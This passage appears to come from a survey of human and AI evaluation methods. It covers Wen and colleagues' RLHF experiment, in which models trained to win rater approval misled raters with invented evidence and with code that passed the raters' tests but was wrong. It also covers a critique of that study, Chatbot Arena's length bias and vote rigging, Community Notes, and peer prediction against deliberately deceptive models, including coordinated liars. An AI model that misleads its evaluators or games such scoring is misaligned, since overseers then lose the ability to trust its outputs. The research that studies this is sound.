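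Better instructions can reduce this kind of disagreement. In one task, the students had to decide whether foreign-policy memos discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Their alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64 after the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Part of the gain may have come from the students classifying the same texts again under rules they had written themselves. However, most recent models also agreed with the students better under the new rules, so the rules must have helped.

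Alpha can be misleading when a category is rare. In four of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, the students agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but alpha was below 0.45 because few texts belonged to the category. With only 100 texts, changing a single label can also change alpha a lot. Evaluators who look for rare mistakes in AI outputs will have the same difficulty.

### Outputs trained to please the rater

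None of these studies trained a model to win the raters' approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of doing so. It used two small models, of seven billion parameters each, that were already dated at the time, but the experiment is still important because it measured raters' accuracy before and after the models were trained.

In the first task, a model answered questions about long stories by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The raters were 35 people from the freelance website Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They saw the story, both options and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second task, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Ten computing students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they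 could run it on test cases of their own.

Both tasks have known answers. For the stories, three to five people working without a time limit had established the right option. For the programs, an average of 34 prepared tests determined whether they worked. The researchers compared raters' verdicts on outputs from before and after training, using 250 questions per task, and did not tell raters which outputs were which.

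They tried two reward models for the stories. One was task-specific and trained to imitate people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was general and trained to imitate votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This was a reasonable imitation of a rater's checks, since they had noticed that raters tried only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

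| | Change in raters' approval | Raters' errors before and after training | Wrong outputs approved before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The models barely improved at either task, although raters approved their outputs more often. When the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were right only 41.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the change.

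Raters' comments suggest how this happened. The arguments about stories became more consistent, but they used selective or invented evidence and contained subtle errors about cause and effect. The programs became harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. Many passed every test the raters wrote but were still wrong.

### Whether better pay or more raters would have helped

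These raters earned $3 for each correct verdict on a story and $1.50 for each wrong one. The researchers knew all the answers, so they could in effect check every item. Checking every item gives raters a stronger incentive than spot checks could with the same bonus, but the raters still approved most of the wrong answers after training.

The payment for judging programs also depended on how sure raters said they were:

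| Stated confidence in the verdict | Paid if right | Paid if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $9 | $1 |
| Fairly sure | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

The payment rule rewards correct verdicts, but it also rewards overstated confidence. A rater who has no idea can expect $5 for guessing and claiming to be certain, $3 for guessing and claiming to be fairly sure, and $2 for admitting ignorance. Wen and colleagues report that training made raters more confident in their wrong verdicts, but they warn that the confidence figures should be read with caution because they designed the payment to discourage "unsure" answers.

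The study analysed the verdicts individually, so we have to estimate the effect of pooling them. We assume that eleven raters judge each wrong answer about a story, that they err independently, and that every wrong answer is equally convincing. Before training with the task-specific reward, taking the majority verdict would lower the approval rate for wrong answers from 41% for a single rater to 27%. After training, it would raise the rate from 65% to 85%.

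Some wrong answers are more convincing than others, and a majority vote would catch any that fooled fewer than half the raters. But the programming results suggest that raters' errors were far from independent. Individual verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the program was correct and 0.63 with other raters' verdicts. If correctness were the only thing linking two raters, their verdicts would have a correlation of just 0.49², or about 0.24. After removing that part, the correlation between their errors is about 0.5. By the formula for effective crowd size, any number of such raters would then count as no more than about two independent ones.

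This estimate is rough, but it has an obvious explanation. The raters all wrote a few simple tests, and whether a program passed the two easiest prepared tests predicted their verdicts better than whether it was correct. An evaluator could reduce the shared error by giving each rater a different kind of test to write, such as very large numbers, an empty list or repeated values. One valid failing test would be enough to reject the program even if ten other raters found nothing, so a majority vote would be the wrong way to combine the results.

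None of these studies combines a non-expert crowd, a payment that rewards the truth, and AI outputs that are hard to judge. Wen and colleagues come closest. They used deceptive outputs and paid for correct verdicts, but did not pool the verdicts. Gienapp and colleagues pooled verdicts on AI outputs, but paid a flat fee and did not ask whether the outputs were true.

### How realistic the training was

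Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, question whether ordinary RLHF would produce such misleading outputs. They examined the code and found that during training, the model received only the first 482 tokens (word fragments) of each story, while the full stories average about 5,000. In most cases, that was too little text to determine the right answer. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good.

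When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. They then repeated the experiment with the general reward and gave both models the full text. They also switched to a newer model that could read longer texts and had it reason step by step before answering. This time reward and accuracy rose together.

The shortened text was not the only cause of the original result. When Chandna and colleagues kept their newer model and new prompts but cut the stories again, accuracy was much lower than with the full text, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. They also did not retrain the model with the task-specific reward or rerun the programming experiment, in which the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. They would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained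 most of the programming result.

In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers say that cutting off long texts is common in training software, and that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

The critique weakens the claim that standard training misleads people to this extent. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, and the flaws they found do not affect its measurement of raters. It is worrying that a model given only the opening of a story used confident arguments to persuade raters to accept wrong answers, even though the raters had the full story and three minutes to check. These experiments do not show how often a well-trained model would produce such arguments. Chandna and colleagues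 consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models.

### Giving raters help

The raters who judged stories saw an argument for the model's answer and none for the alternative. In a debate, a second debater defends the alternative. In their reply, the original researchers cite two early experiments with debate, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024). Both used stories from the same collection and judges who could not read the whole text, and both reported that debate helped. The story contains evidence for the right answer, so an honest debater can point the judge to it. A mistake in a research-level proof may be much harder to show to someone who cannot follow the rest of the proof.

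Software that analyzes a model's internal activity could also warn raters about misleading outputs. Wen and colleagues tested one such method, which had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them in response to a certain trigger. It did no better than chance on programs from the model trained to win approval. Such software may therefore be useless for detecting errors that nobody intended, even if it detects deliberate sabotage.

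Raters can share the work with AI judges instead. Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several language models classify every text and asking people to review the ones on which the models disagree. They propose this mainly to find unclear instructions, but an evaluator could also use it to divide the judging between models and people.

Passing an AI judge's uncertain judgements to people improves accuracy only if people do better than the AI on those items. Suppose an AI judge has high confidence scores for 800 of 1,000 answers and is right on 95% of those, but on only 60% of the other 200. Its overall accuracy is 88%. If people judge the 200 uncertain answers instead and are right on 80% of them, overall accuracy rises to 92%. If people also find those answers difficult and are right on only 55%, overall accuracy falls to 87%, and the evaluator has also paid for 200 human judgements.

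Nakamura and colleagues' data suggest that the second case may be common. In the seven tasks with better agreement, the models matched a student's classification 89% of the time when the other two students agreed, but only 66% of the time when they didn't. The same texts were mostly difficult for both people and models. Dividing the work would be more useful for AI outputs if people had knowledge that the models lacked, such as how a procedure is done in their own hospital. Even then, a wrong answer that all the models accept will never reach a person.

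## Field evidence: public voting on AI outputs

The experiments in the previous section used at most a few hundred people, who judged what the researchers gave them. Two public systems collect judgements from volunteers on a far larger scale. Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by their users' votes. Community Notes decides which short factual notes the social network X shows under misleading posts, and since 2025 X has let AI systems write some of those notes.

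### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a ranking

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any question, and two models answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes for one of the answers, declares a tie or rejects both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so people can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

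Simply counting wins would be unfair to a model that had faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a score ξ such that

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B)).

This is the formula developers use for reward models in RLHF, except that each score is for a whole model instead of a single output. Software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, then rescales them so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a vote.

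If A wins 64 of its 100 contests with B, the odds are 64/36, or 1.78, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points. If B wins 57 of 100 against C, B leads C by 49 points. The model then predicts that A would beat C 70% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly.

That prediction assumes that every model has a single level of quality, which is doubtful. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1460 on general questions and Grok 4.1 scored 1465, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*. On difficult specialist questions, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440. By the formula, Grok would win 51% of the general contests and Opus 65% of the specialist ones, so which model ranks higher overall depends on what visitors ask.

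### The check against experts

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared the site's votes with expert opinion when it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. They sampled contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. Berkeley graduate students then judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them, spending three to five minutes on each pair and using a search engine to check facts.

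Voters agreed with individual experts 73% to 83% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other 79% of the time on one set of contests and 90% on the other. Chiang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

These percentages look better than they are, because GPT-4-Turbo usually won. Leaving ties aside, one expert preferred it to the weakest model 89% of the time, so a voter who always chose it would have agreed with this expert more often than the real voters did (73%). The model names were hidden, but a voter who always picked the longer or more polished answer might have come close to 89%.

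The voters ranked the models in the right order. They preferred GPT-4-Turbo to the weakest model 81% of the time, which implies a lead of about 250 points, while the experts' choices imply 330 to 370. The voters' result would be the same if about 18% of them had chosen at random and the rest had judged like the experts. Random voting shrinks the gaps between models without changing their order, and a site with millions of votes can measure small gaps. But a shared preference for something other than quality can reverse the order, however many people vote.

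### Arena in 2026

Arena is now much larger, and reports more than 10 million monthly users, 700 million conversations and 82 million votes. In October 2026 it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. Its investors include venture capital firms and the University of California's investment arm. It earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, and LMArena (2026) names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. Arena therefore ranks its own customers' models, which gives it a reason to keep them happy, but it also has a reason to protect its reputation for accuracy.

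Arena publishes separate rankings for difficult questions. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, the "expert" ranking uses the 5.5% of questions that a language model classifies as typical of an expert. Arena's help page attributes these questions to "expert contributors", but the language model is given only the question, and nobody verifies who asked it or who voted on the answers.

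The scores of the top 30 models span 84 points in this ranking, compared with 56 in same-sized random samples of all votes. LMArena takes the wider spread as a sign that expert questions distinguish better between models. That may be so, but a strong shared preference for confident answers would also widen the spread.

A comparison with GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional work that relies on expert annotations, provides better evidence. LMArena's ranking and GDPval's both put Claude Opus 4.1 first and Grok 4 and GPT-4o in the last two places. They differ only on whether GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro comes second. However, the comparison covers only five models, and LMArena did not know which version of Opus 4.1 OpenAI had tested. This matters because Opus ranked below both GPT-5 and Gemini on LMArena when its reasoning mode was off.

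In October 2026 Arena also introduced an alignment ranking, which covers actions the user did not authorise, facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have completed a task. An ordinary reader could easily miss all three. For example, an answer that falsely reports success may look just like an honest one.

### Votes for length and tone

Arena's operators have studied how much style affects votes. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added features such as length to the ranking formula:

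P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ*d*)).

Here γ is the effect of length on votes, and *d* is how much longer A's answer is than the other answer, divided by their combined length. Dividing by the combined length makes sense because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. The software can separate γ from the models' quality because the same model sometimes gives the longer answer and sometimes the shorter.

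Of the features tested, length had the largest effect on votes, ahead of headings, bold type and lists. Correcting for all four moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most leading models and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rank.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues later estimated γ for length at 0.238 in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. One extra unit of length on their scale therefore adds about 41 points, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 56%. If A leads B by 100 points and its answers are always one unit longer, 41 points of that lead come from length.

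They also found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But once the formula accounted for length, formatting and which models were competing, the effects of tone were much too small to explain that win rate. Better models probably also tend to sound more cheerful.

The correction may remove too much or too little. Some long answers are better because they explain each step, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish this from padding. The method also corrects only for features that somebody has thought to measure. Software can easily count words, but it would have to check facts to measure how much an answer gained from an invented reference.

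*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately from other qualities improved language models' judgements but did not significantly improve crowd workers' judgements. Asking people to pay attention to accuracy evidently isn't enough if they can't see the errors or don't look for them.

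### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Developers can enter several versions of an unreleased model in Arena under aliases and later publish only one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google between January and March 2025. Some of these researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

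A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes the best one gets a higher score partly through luck. After 3,000 votes against equally good opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points. If a developer tests 50 identical versions, the highest score will on average be about 14 points too high. In its reply to the study, Arena estimated about 11 points under these conditions and said the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

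Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models in between. Arena correctly objects that the difference is within the margin of error, but a developer who publishes the higher score still moves up four places until more votes come in.

Voters may also like some versions better than others. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of another model, one scored 1059 and the other 1097. They also simulated the gain from choosing among many versions, but reported conflicting gains of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena replies that such figures depend entirely on how different the researchers assume the versions to be.

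If voters reliably recognised the best answers, testing would help developers find their best model, which Arena considers a good thing. But suppose ten versions are equally accurate and differ in tone, so that their true scores vary with a standard deviation of 15 points. After 3,000 votes each, choosing the top scorer would gain the developer about 21 points on average. New votes would not remove this gain, because people do prefer that version. Choosing among versions this way has the same effect as training a model to please raters, but works more slowly.

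Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to appeal to voters. Correcting for length, formatting and tone lowered its rank. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then changed its rules.

Developers can also train on the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 30% between them. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena points out that a language model judged this test, so it doesn't show how much human voters would have preferred the new answers.

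### What voters gain by being careful

Arena doesn't pay its voters. They get free access to models that might otherwise cost money, and voting reveals which models they were talking to. Both rewards are the same for a careful vote and a random one. Surge AI claims that voters skim the answers for two seconds and don't check facts. The company sells human ratings, so it has a commercial interest in saying this, but Arena gives voters no incentive to be more careful.

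Voters have an advantage over paid raters in that they chose the question. Someone who asks for help with a program may run the code before voting, and someone who asks about their own profession may notice a mistake. But people also ask questions because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to judge the response.

Some voters may want a particular model to win, like the raters who misreport to steer a model's training. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) tested dishonest votes offline by adding them to a copy of 1.7 million past votes for 129 models. A few hundred new votes were enough to improve a model's rank.

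This is possible because neighbouring scores are close. For example, if a model has won half of 3,000 contests, 200 extra wins raise its score by about 22 points. In the experiment with identical copies, 17 points were enough to pass four models.

Hiding the models' names makes rigging harder, and Arena filters out conversations that mention them. Chiang and colleagues also look for users whose votes differ sharply from earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried this on 25 ordinary users and 25 who had entered repetitive or meaningless text. The stricter setting caught 13 of the suspicious users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. Someone rigging votes would presumably behave less strangely than these suspicious users. The method may also flag a careful voter who notices errors that most people miss. The vote-rigging study tested several other defences and concluded that Arena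 needs stronger ones.

### Community Notes and the search for agreement between opponents

On X, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X publishes a note only if it appeals to raters who usually disagree with each other, because under majority rule a large political faction could approve whatever suited it. This method is called bridging, and Meta uses it too.

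The software predicts the rating that rater *u* will give note *n*, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is a general average, *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term is the rater's viewpoint times the note's viewpoint, which is positive if they are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The software finds the numbers that best fit all the past ratings, so people who tend to disagree end up with viewpoints of opposite sign, even though their politics are not an input.

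X publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Suppose that μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Ninety raters from the first camp and ten from the second rate two notes:

| | First camp's average rating | Second camp's average rating | Average of all 100 ratings | Note's viewpoint *f*ₙ | Note's helpfulness *i*ₙ |
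|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Note B | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Note B has the higher average because most of the raters come from the camp that likes it. But its viewpoint explains that support, so its helpfulness is only 0.20, and X publishes note A instead. The real software also penalises large numbers, five times as heavily for helpfulness and generosity as for viewpoints. It therefore attributes votes to viewpoint where possible before giving a note credit for being helpful.

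### Accurate notes that stay hidden

Bridging measures broad approval, not accuracy, so the formula gives the same result whether the notes are true or false. Note A may contain a chemistry mistake that neither camp knows enough to notice, and Note B may be true but embarrassing to the second camp.

*Community Notes* (2025) mentions critics' complaints that X publishes few of the notes people write and that voting takes time. Some unpublished notes are wrong or unnecessary, so a low publication rate doesn't show how many accurate notes X withholds. Someone would have to check the unpublished notes without relying on the raters. The delay is a problem in any case, because people may read and share a post long before the raters agree on a note.

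The software also describes each viewpoint by a single number. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X does this to avoid fitting accidental patterns in the data, and that X expects to use more numbers as the data grow. With one number, the software can require agreement between left and right, for example, but not also between people who know the subject and people who don't.

### Standing that depends on the outcome

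Contributors gain or lose standing depending on how their ratings compare with the final result. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), contributors who call a note helpful may receive negative feedback if the software later classifies it as not helpful. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) reports that the software scores the raters after a first round of calculations, removes those with low scores, and recalculates the notes' helpfulness.

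This is a form of output agreement in which each rating is compared with the final result instead of another rater's report. Suppose that 60% of the first camp and nobody in the second call an accurate note helpful. With the numbers used above, its helpfulness is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, which is below the cut-off for "not helpful" (−0.05 or −0.08, depending on the source). The people who correctly supported the note may therefore lose standing. A rater who expects this does better by calling the note unhelpful or not rating it.

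The rule is harder to exploit than ordinary output agreement because one camp cannot produce a favourable result by voting together. But both camps could still base their votes on something easy to see, such as whether a note links to a well-known newspaper. Their votes would then match the outcome nearly every time without anyone opening the link.

A dishonest group could also try to look like two opposing camps, because the software estimates people's viewpoints only from their ratings. X looks for groups of accounts that rate alike and sometimes waits for more ratings before confirming that a note is helpful (*Gaming Consensus*, 2026).

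### Notes written by AI

An AI system can write notes far faster than people can, but each note still needs ratings from both camps. Unless the number of raters also grows, each rater will have less time per note, a shortage of judges that AI developers also face.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) compares notes written by people, by AI and by the two together. It runs X's software on every rating up to 5 May 2026 and measures each note's quality by its helpfulness, *i*ₙ. This score shows which notes appeal to both camps, but a mistaken note that persuaded both would also score well. The comparison includes only notes that the software had classified as helpful or not helpful, so it leaves out notes like B, which remain undecided because the camps disagree.

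X has published the software and the ratings. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the software independently and reproduced 99.7% of the notes' actual classifications. Publishing them lets outsiders check X's decisions, but it also gives developers what they need to train a model to write notes that both camps will approve. This training might teach the model to be accurate and fair, but it might also teach it to avoid true statements that one camp dislikes, or to make false ones that sound reasonable to everybody.

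### What each system can correct

Arena and Community Notes combine judgements at different levels. On Arena, usually only the person who asked the question votes on the answers, so nobody else can correct that vote. Pooling millions of votes gives a precise comparison of models but very little evidence about whether any particular answer is right. Community Notes combines many ratings of the same note into a verdict on that note, which is closer to what an evaluator needs for a single proof or legal opinion.

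Arena voters judge alone, so they don't copy one another, although many have similar tastes. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be AI hobbyists and researchers. Community Notes raters may be influenced by others once a note appears in public. However, X's software adjusts for raters' partisanship, while Arena's formula treats all voters as if they judged by the same standard.

Neither system pays raters for their effort, but Community Notes gives them a reason to think about their verdicts, because a bad record reduces their influence. However, they may put that effort into predicting what other people will accept instead of finding out whether the note is true.

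Bridging and Arena's style correction also address different mistakes. Bridging removes support that depends on a rater's viewpoint, so it can't correct an error that both camps make. Arena's style correction can reduce a bias that every voter has, because software measures an answer's length independently of the votes. An evaluator of AI outputs could use both, by correcting for length and requiring approval from groups of raters who usually disagree. For a difficult proof, those groups would have to differ in mathematical knowledge, and at least one would have to be able to find the mistake.

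## Experiments: language models in the raters' place

Most peer payments are hard to explain to people, and some require raters to state probabilities, which people do badly. Neither is a problem for a language model. It writes by giving a probability to every possible next word, so an evaluator can read off the probability it assigns to any text. It also doesn't need to understand the payment rule, because a developer can use the payment as a reward in training, which pushes the model towards whatever scores well. Models therefore fit theorems about raters who maximise their payment better than people do, but training will also exploit any flaw in the rule.

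Lu, Xu and colleagues used language models to apply peer prediction to written reviews in 2024. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to evaluate and train language models themselves.

### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

In their method, several models, the participants, answer the same question. Another model, the predictor, may be much weaker. The evaluator then does the following:

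1. Pick one participant's answer as the source and another's as the target.
2. Show the predictor the question and record the log-probability it gives to the target's exact answer.
3. Show it the source's answer as well, and record the log-probability again.
4. Credit the source with the increase, ln P(target | source) − ln P(target).
5. Repeat for every pair of participants and every predictor, and add up each participant's credits.

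The instructions describe the participants as two students, Alice and Bob, who work independently. The predictor first sees three earlier questions with their answers, so it can learn Bob's habits before predicting his next answer. A reward based on the logarithmic scoring rule can also encourage the predictor to state honest probabilities, but Qiu and colleagues left it out of their experiments because they expected small models to be honest anyway.

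In slides about the method, Qiu and colleagues use a problem from the 1982 SAT, an American university entrance test. How many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3? The correct answer is 4, but the obvious answer is 3, which the test's writers believed was correct.

Suppose that every model answers either 3 or 4, and the predictor initially gives each model an 80% chance of answering 3. These invented probabilities produce the following scores:

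| Source's answer | Target's answer | Predictor's probability for the target's answer | Source's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 80% to 85% | 0.06 |
| 3 | 4 | 20% to 15% | −0.29 |
| 4 | 3 | 80% to 60% | −0.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 20% to 40% | 0.69 |

If a model reaches the answer 4, the probability that another model agrees is 40%. Answering 4 then earns it an average of 0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 0.29 = 0.10, while answering 3 earns −0.08. A model that reaches the answer 3 earns an average of 0.01 by answering 3 and −0.14 by answering 4, so both models do best by reporting the answer they reached.

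A score that gives models a good incentive can still rank them badly. If Ann and Ben answer 3 and Cal correctly answers 4, Ann and Ben each score 0.06 − 0.29 = −0.23, while Cal scores −0.58. An evaluator who ranked the three models by their scores on this question would put the only correct one last.

With only two participants, both get the same score. A 3 makes a 4 less likely by the same factor as a 4 makes a 3 less likely, so both models score −0.29. The two factors are equal for any pair of answers, as long as the predictor's probabilities are consistent.

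### What the theorems require

The first theorem shows that if all participants and predictors share the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. This holds because the average score is the mutual information between answers, which misreporting cannot increase.

Models with different training data will not share all their beliefs, so the second theorem replaces this assumption with large, diverse pools. The beliefs of the *n* participants and *m* predictors must be independent draws from the same population, and both pools must have at least

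(16(*I* + *L*)/ε) ln((*I* + *L*)/ε + |*A*|/δ)

members. Here *I* limits how strongly one answer can change the probability of another, *L* limits how much members of the population disagree about an answer's probability, and |*A*| is the number of possible answers. With probability 1 − δ, no one can then gain more than ε by being the only one to lie. The theorem applies to a variant that averages the predictors' probabilities before taking logarithms. It doesn't say that honesty pays more than other equilibria.

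The theorem's guarantee applies only to very large pools of participants and predictors. If *I* and *L* are both 1, ε is 0.1 and δ is 5%, a question with four possible answers needs about 1,470 of each. If the answer can be any text of up to about a thousand characters, the number rises to about 1.6 million of each. The method may work with far fewer, since the theorem gives only a sufficient number. But the experiments used a handful of participants and often a single predictor, so we have to judge the method by their results.

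### Undoing deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

For the training experiment, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to repair it with peer prediction. The participants were four copies of the original Llama model, one of which was told to deceive. The predictor, SmolLM, had only 135 million parameters. For each question, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

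This method recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than the main alternative, LLM-as-a-judge, in which a language model grades each answer directly. The judges were SmolLM itself and a seven-billion-parameter model, about fifty times as large.

It is impressive that such a weak model could provide a useful training signal, but the setup made its task much easier. Honest copies outnumbered the deceptive one three to one, so the predictor only had to detect which answer fitted badly with the others. The good answers in the training pairs also came mostly from models that had never learned to deceive, which a developer would not have if its only capable model were deceptive.

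The experiment was also only a weak test of the scoring rule. The damaged model learned from a fixed set of pairs, so it could not try new answers and see how they scored. Training over many rounds, as in RLHF, would give a model far more chances to find false answers that score well. The same training had little effect when Qiu and colleagues applied it to an ordinary Llama model, so the method restored a lost ability but did little to improve an intact one.

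### Weak predictors and strong participants

Qiu and colleagues told some copies of models with 2, 8 and 27 billion parameters to be honest and others to deceive, then tested how well the scores from predictors of various sizes identified the honest copies. The most surprising result was that peer prediction worked better as the participating models became larger relative to the predictor, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times as large. LLM-as-a-judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge.

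They explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A juror who can solve the case alone learns little from a witness, but one who can't must rely on the witness. Honest testimony then helps a lot and false testimony does a lot of damage, so the two get very different scores.

Detecting wrong answers is a harder test than detecting instructions to lie. Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct, using participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

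| Parameters of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | LLM-as-a-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was better with the three smallest models, but the largest judge beat every version of it. With a seven-billion-parameter predictor, correct answers scored lower than wrong ones on average. Qiu and colleagues say that the correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no fact is always low, but this explains only part of the result. A normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would have a correlation of about 0.8 with correctness.

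Averaging over many questions gives a stronger relationship. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Larger Llama models also tended to score higher than smaller ones. Like the votes on Chatbot Arena, the scores seem more useful for comparing models than for checking a particular answer.

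The advantage of small predictors is also less consistent than the main result suggests. In another test, an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model answered each question, and the researchers counted how often the honest copy scored higher. This rate ranged from 44% to 81% across 36 combinations of predictor and participant. Averaged over the six participant models, it was 73% for the Qwen2.5 predictor with 0.5 billion parameters, 58% for the one with three billion and 74% for the one with seven billion.

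These tests had only two participants, so a predictor with consistent probabilities should have given both copies the same score. The theorems therefore cannot explain why the honest copy usually won. Small models may react differently to honest and false text for some other reason. If so, a deceptive model could learn to imitate whatever feature they react to.

### What counted as deception

In most of these tests, the researchers made a model deceptive by instructing it to give false but extremely convincing answers. They used software to remove any passages in which it admitted to lying. They classified answers by the model's instructions, so an honest participant could be wrong and a deceptive one could be right by accident.

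A model like this gives deceptive answers to every question and has no information about how they will be scored. The tests did not cover a more dangerous model, one that would answer ordinary questions accurately and deceive only when no other participant was likely to notice.

In one test, Qiu and colleagues used a model whose deception came from training. It was the question-answering model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained to win approval, and they compared it with the Llama 2 model it was made from. Small predictors again did better at telling the two apart. This test is more realistic, but the training had the flaws that Chandna and colleagues found, and nobody checked whether the model's answers to these new questions would mislead people.

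Neither the small predictor nor a non-expert human can check the answers, but their tasks differ. The human raters had to decide whether an argument was right, and a persuasive argument misled them. The predictor only estimates how likely one text is after another, which people cannot do for an answer several hundred words long. The experiment therefore suggests that an evaluator may be able to avoid asking non-experts if other strong models give honest answers, but it doesn't show that non-experts can judge strong models.

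### When liars are not outnumbered

The theorems cover only the case where one participant lies at a time. Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four with one, two or three deceptive members. With a seven-billion-parameter predictor, deceptive participants scored lower when there was only one in the group, but higher when there were two or three.

A predictor with 360 million parameters did better. It favoured honest participants when half the group was deceptive and gave mixed results when three quarters were. With this predictor, a participant that switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same would generally have scored lower, even in a mostly deceptive group.

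This is encouraging, but the deceptive models did not coordinate their answers. Each made up its own false answers, which are less likely to agree than honest ones. If all the deceptive models gave the same false answer, each one's answer would help to predict the others'. In the SAT example, if Ann and Ben knew the answer was 4 but both said 3, they would get the same scores as if they had made an honest mistake, and Cal would still come last.

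Qiu and colleagues hope that a large and diverse group would make such cooperation harder. They suggest the same remedy for the problem that participants aren't rewarded for information only they have. In their slides they call these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

### Peer scoring when the designer knows the agents' beliefs

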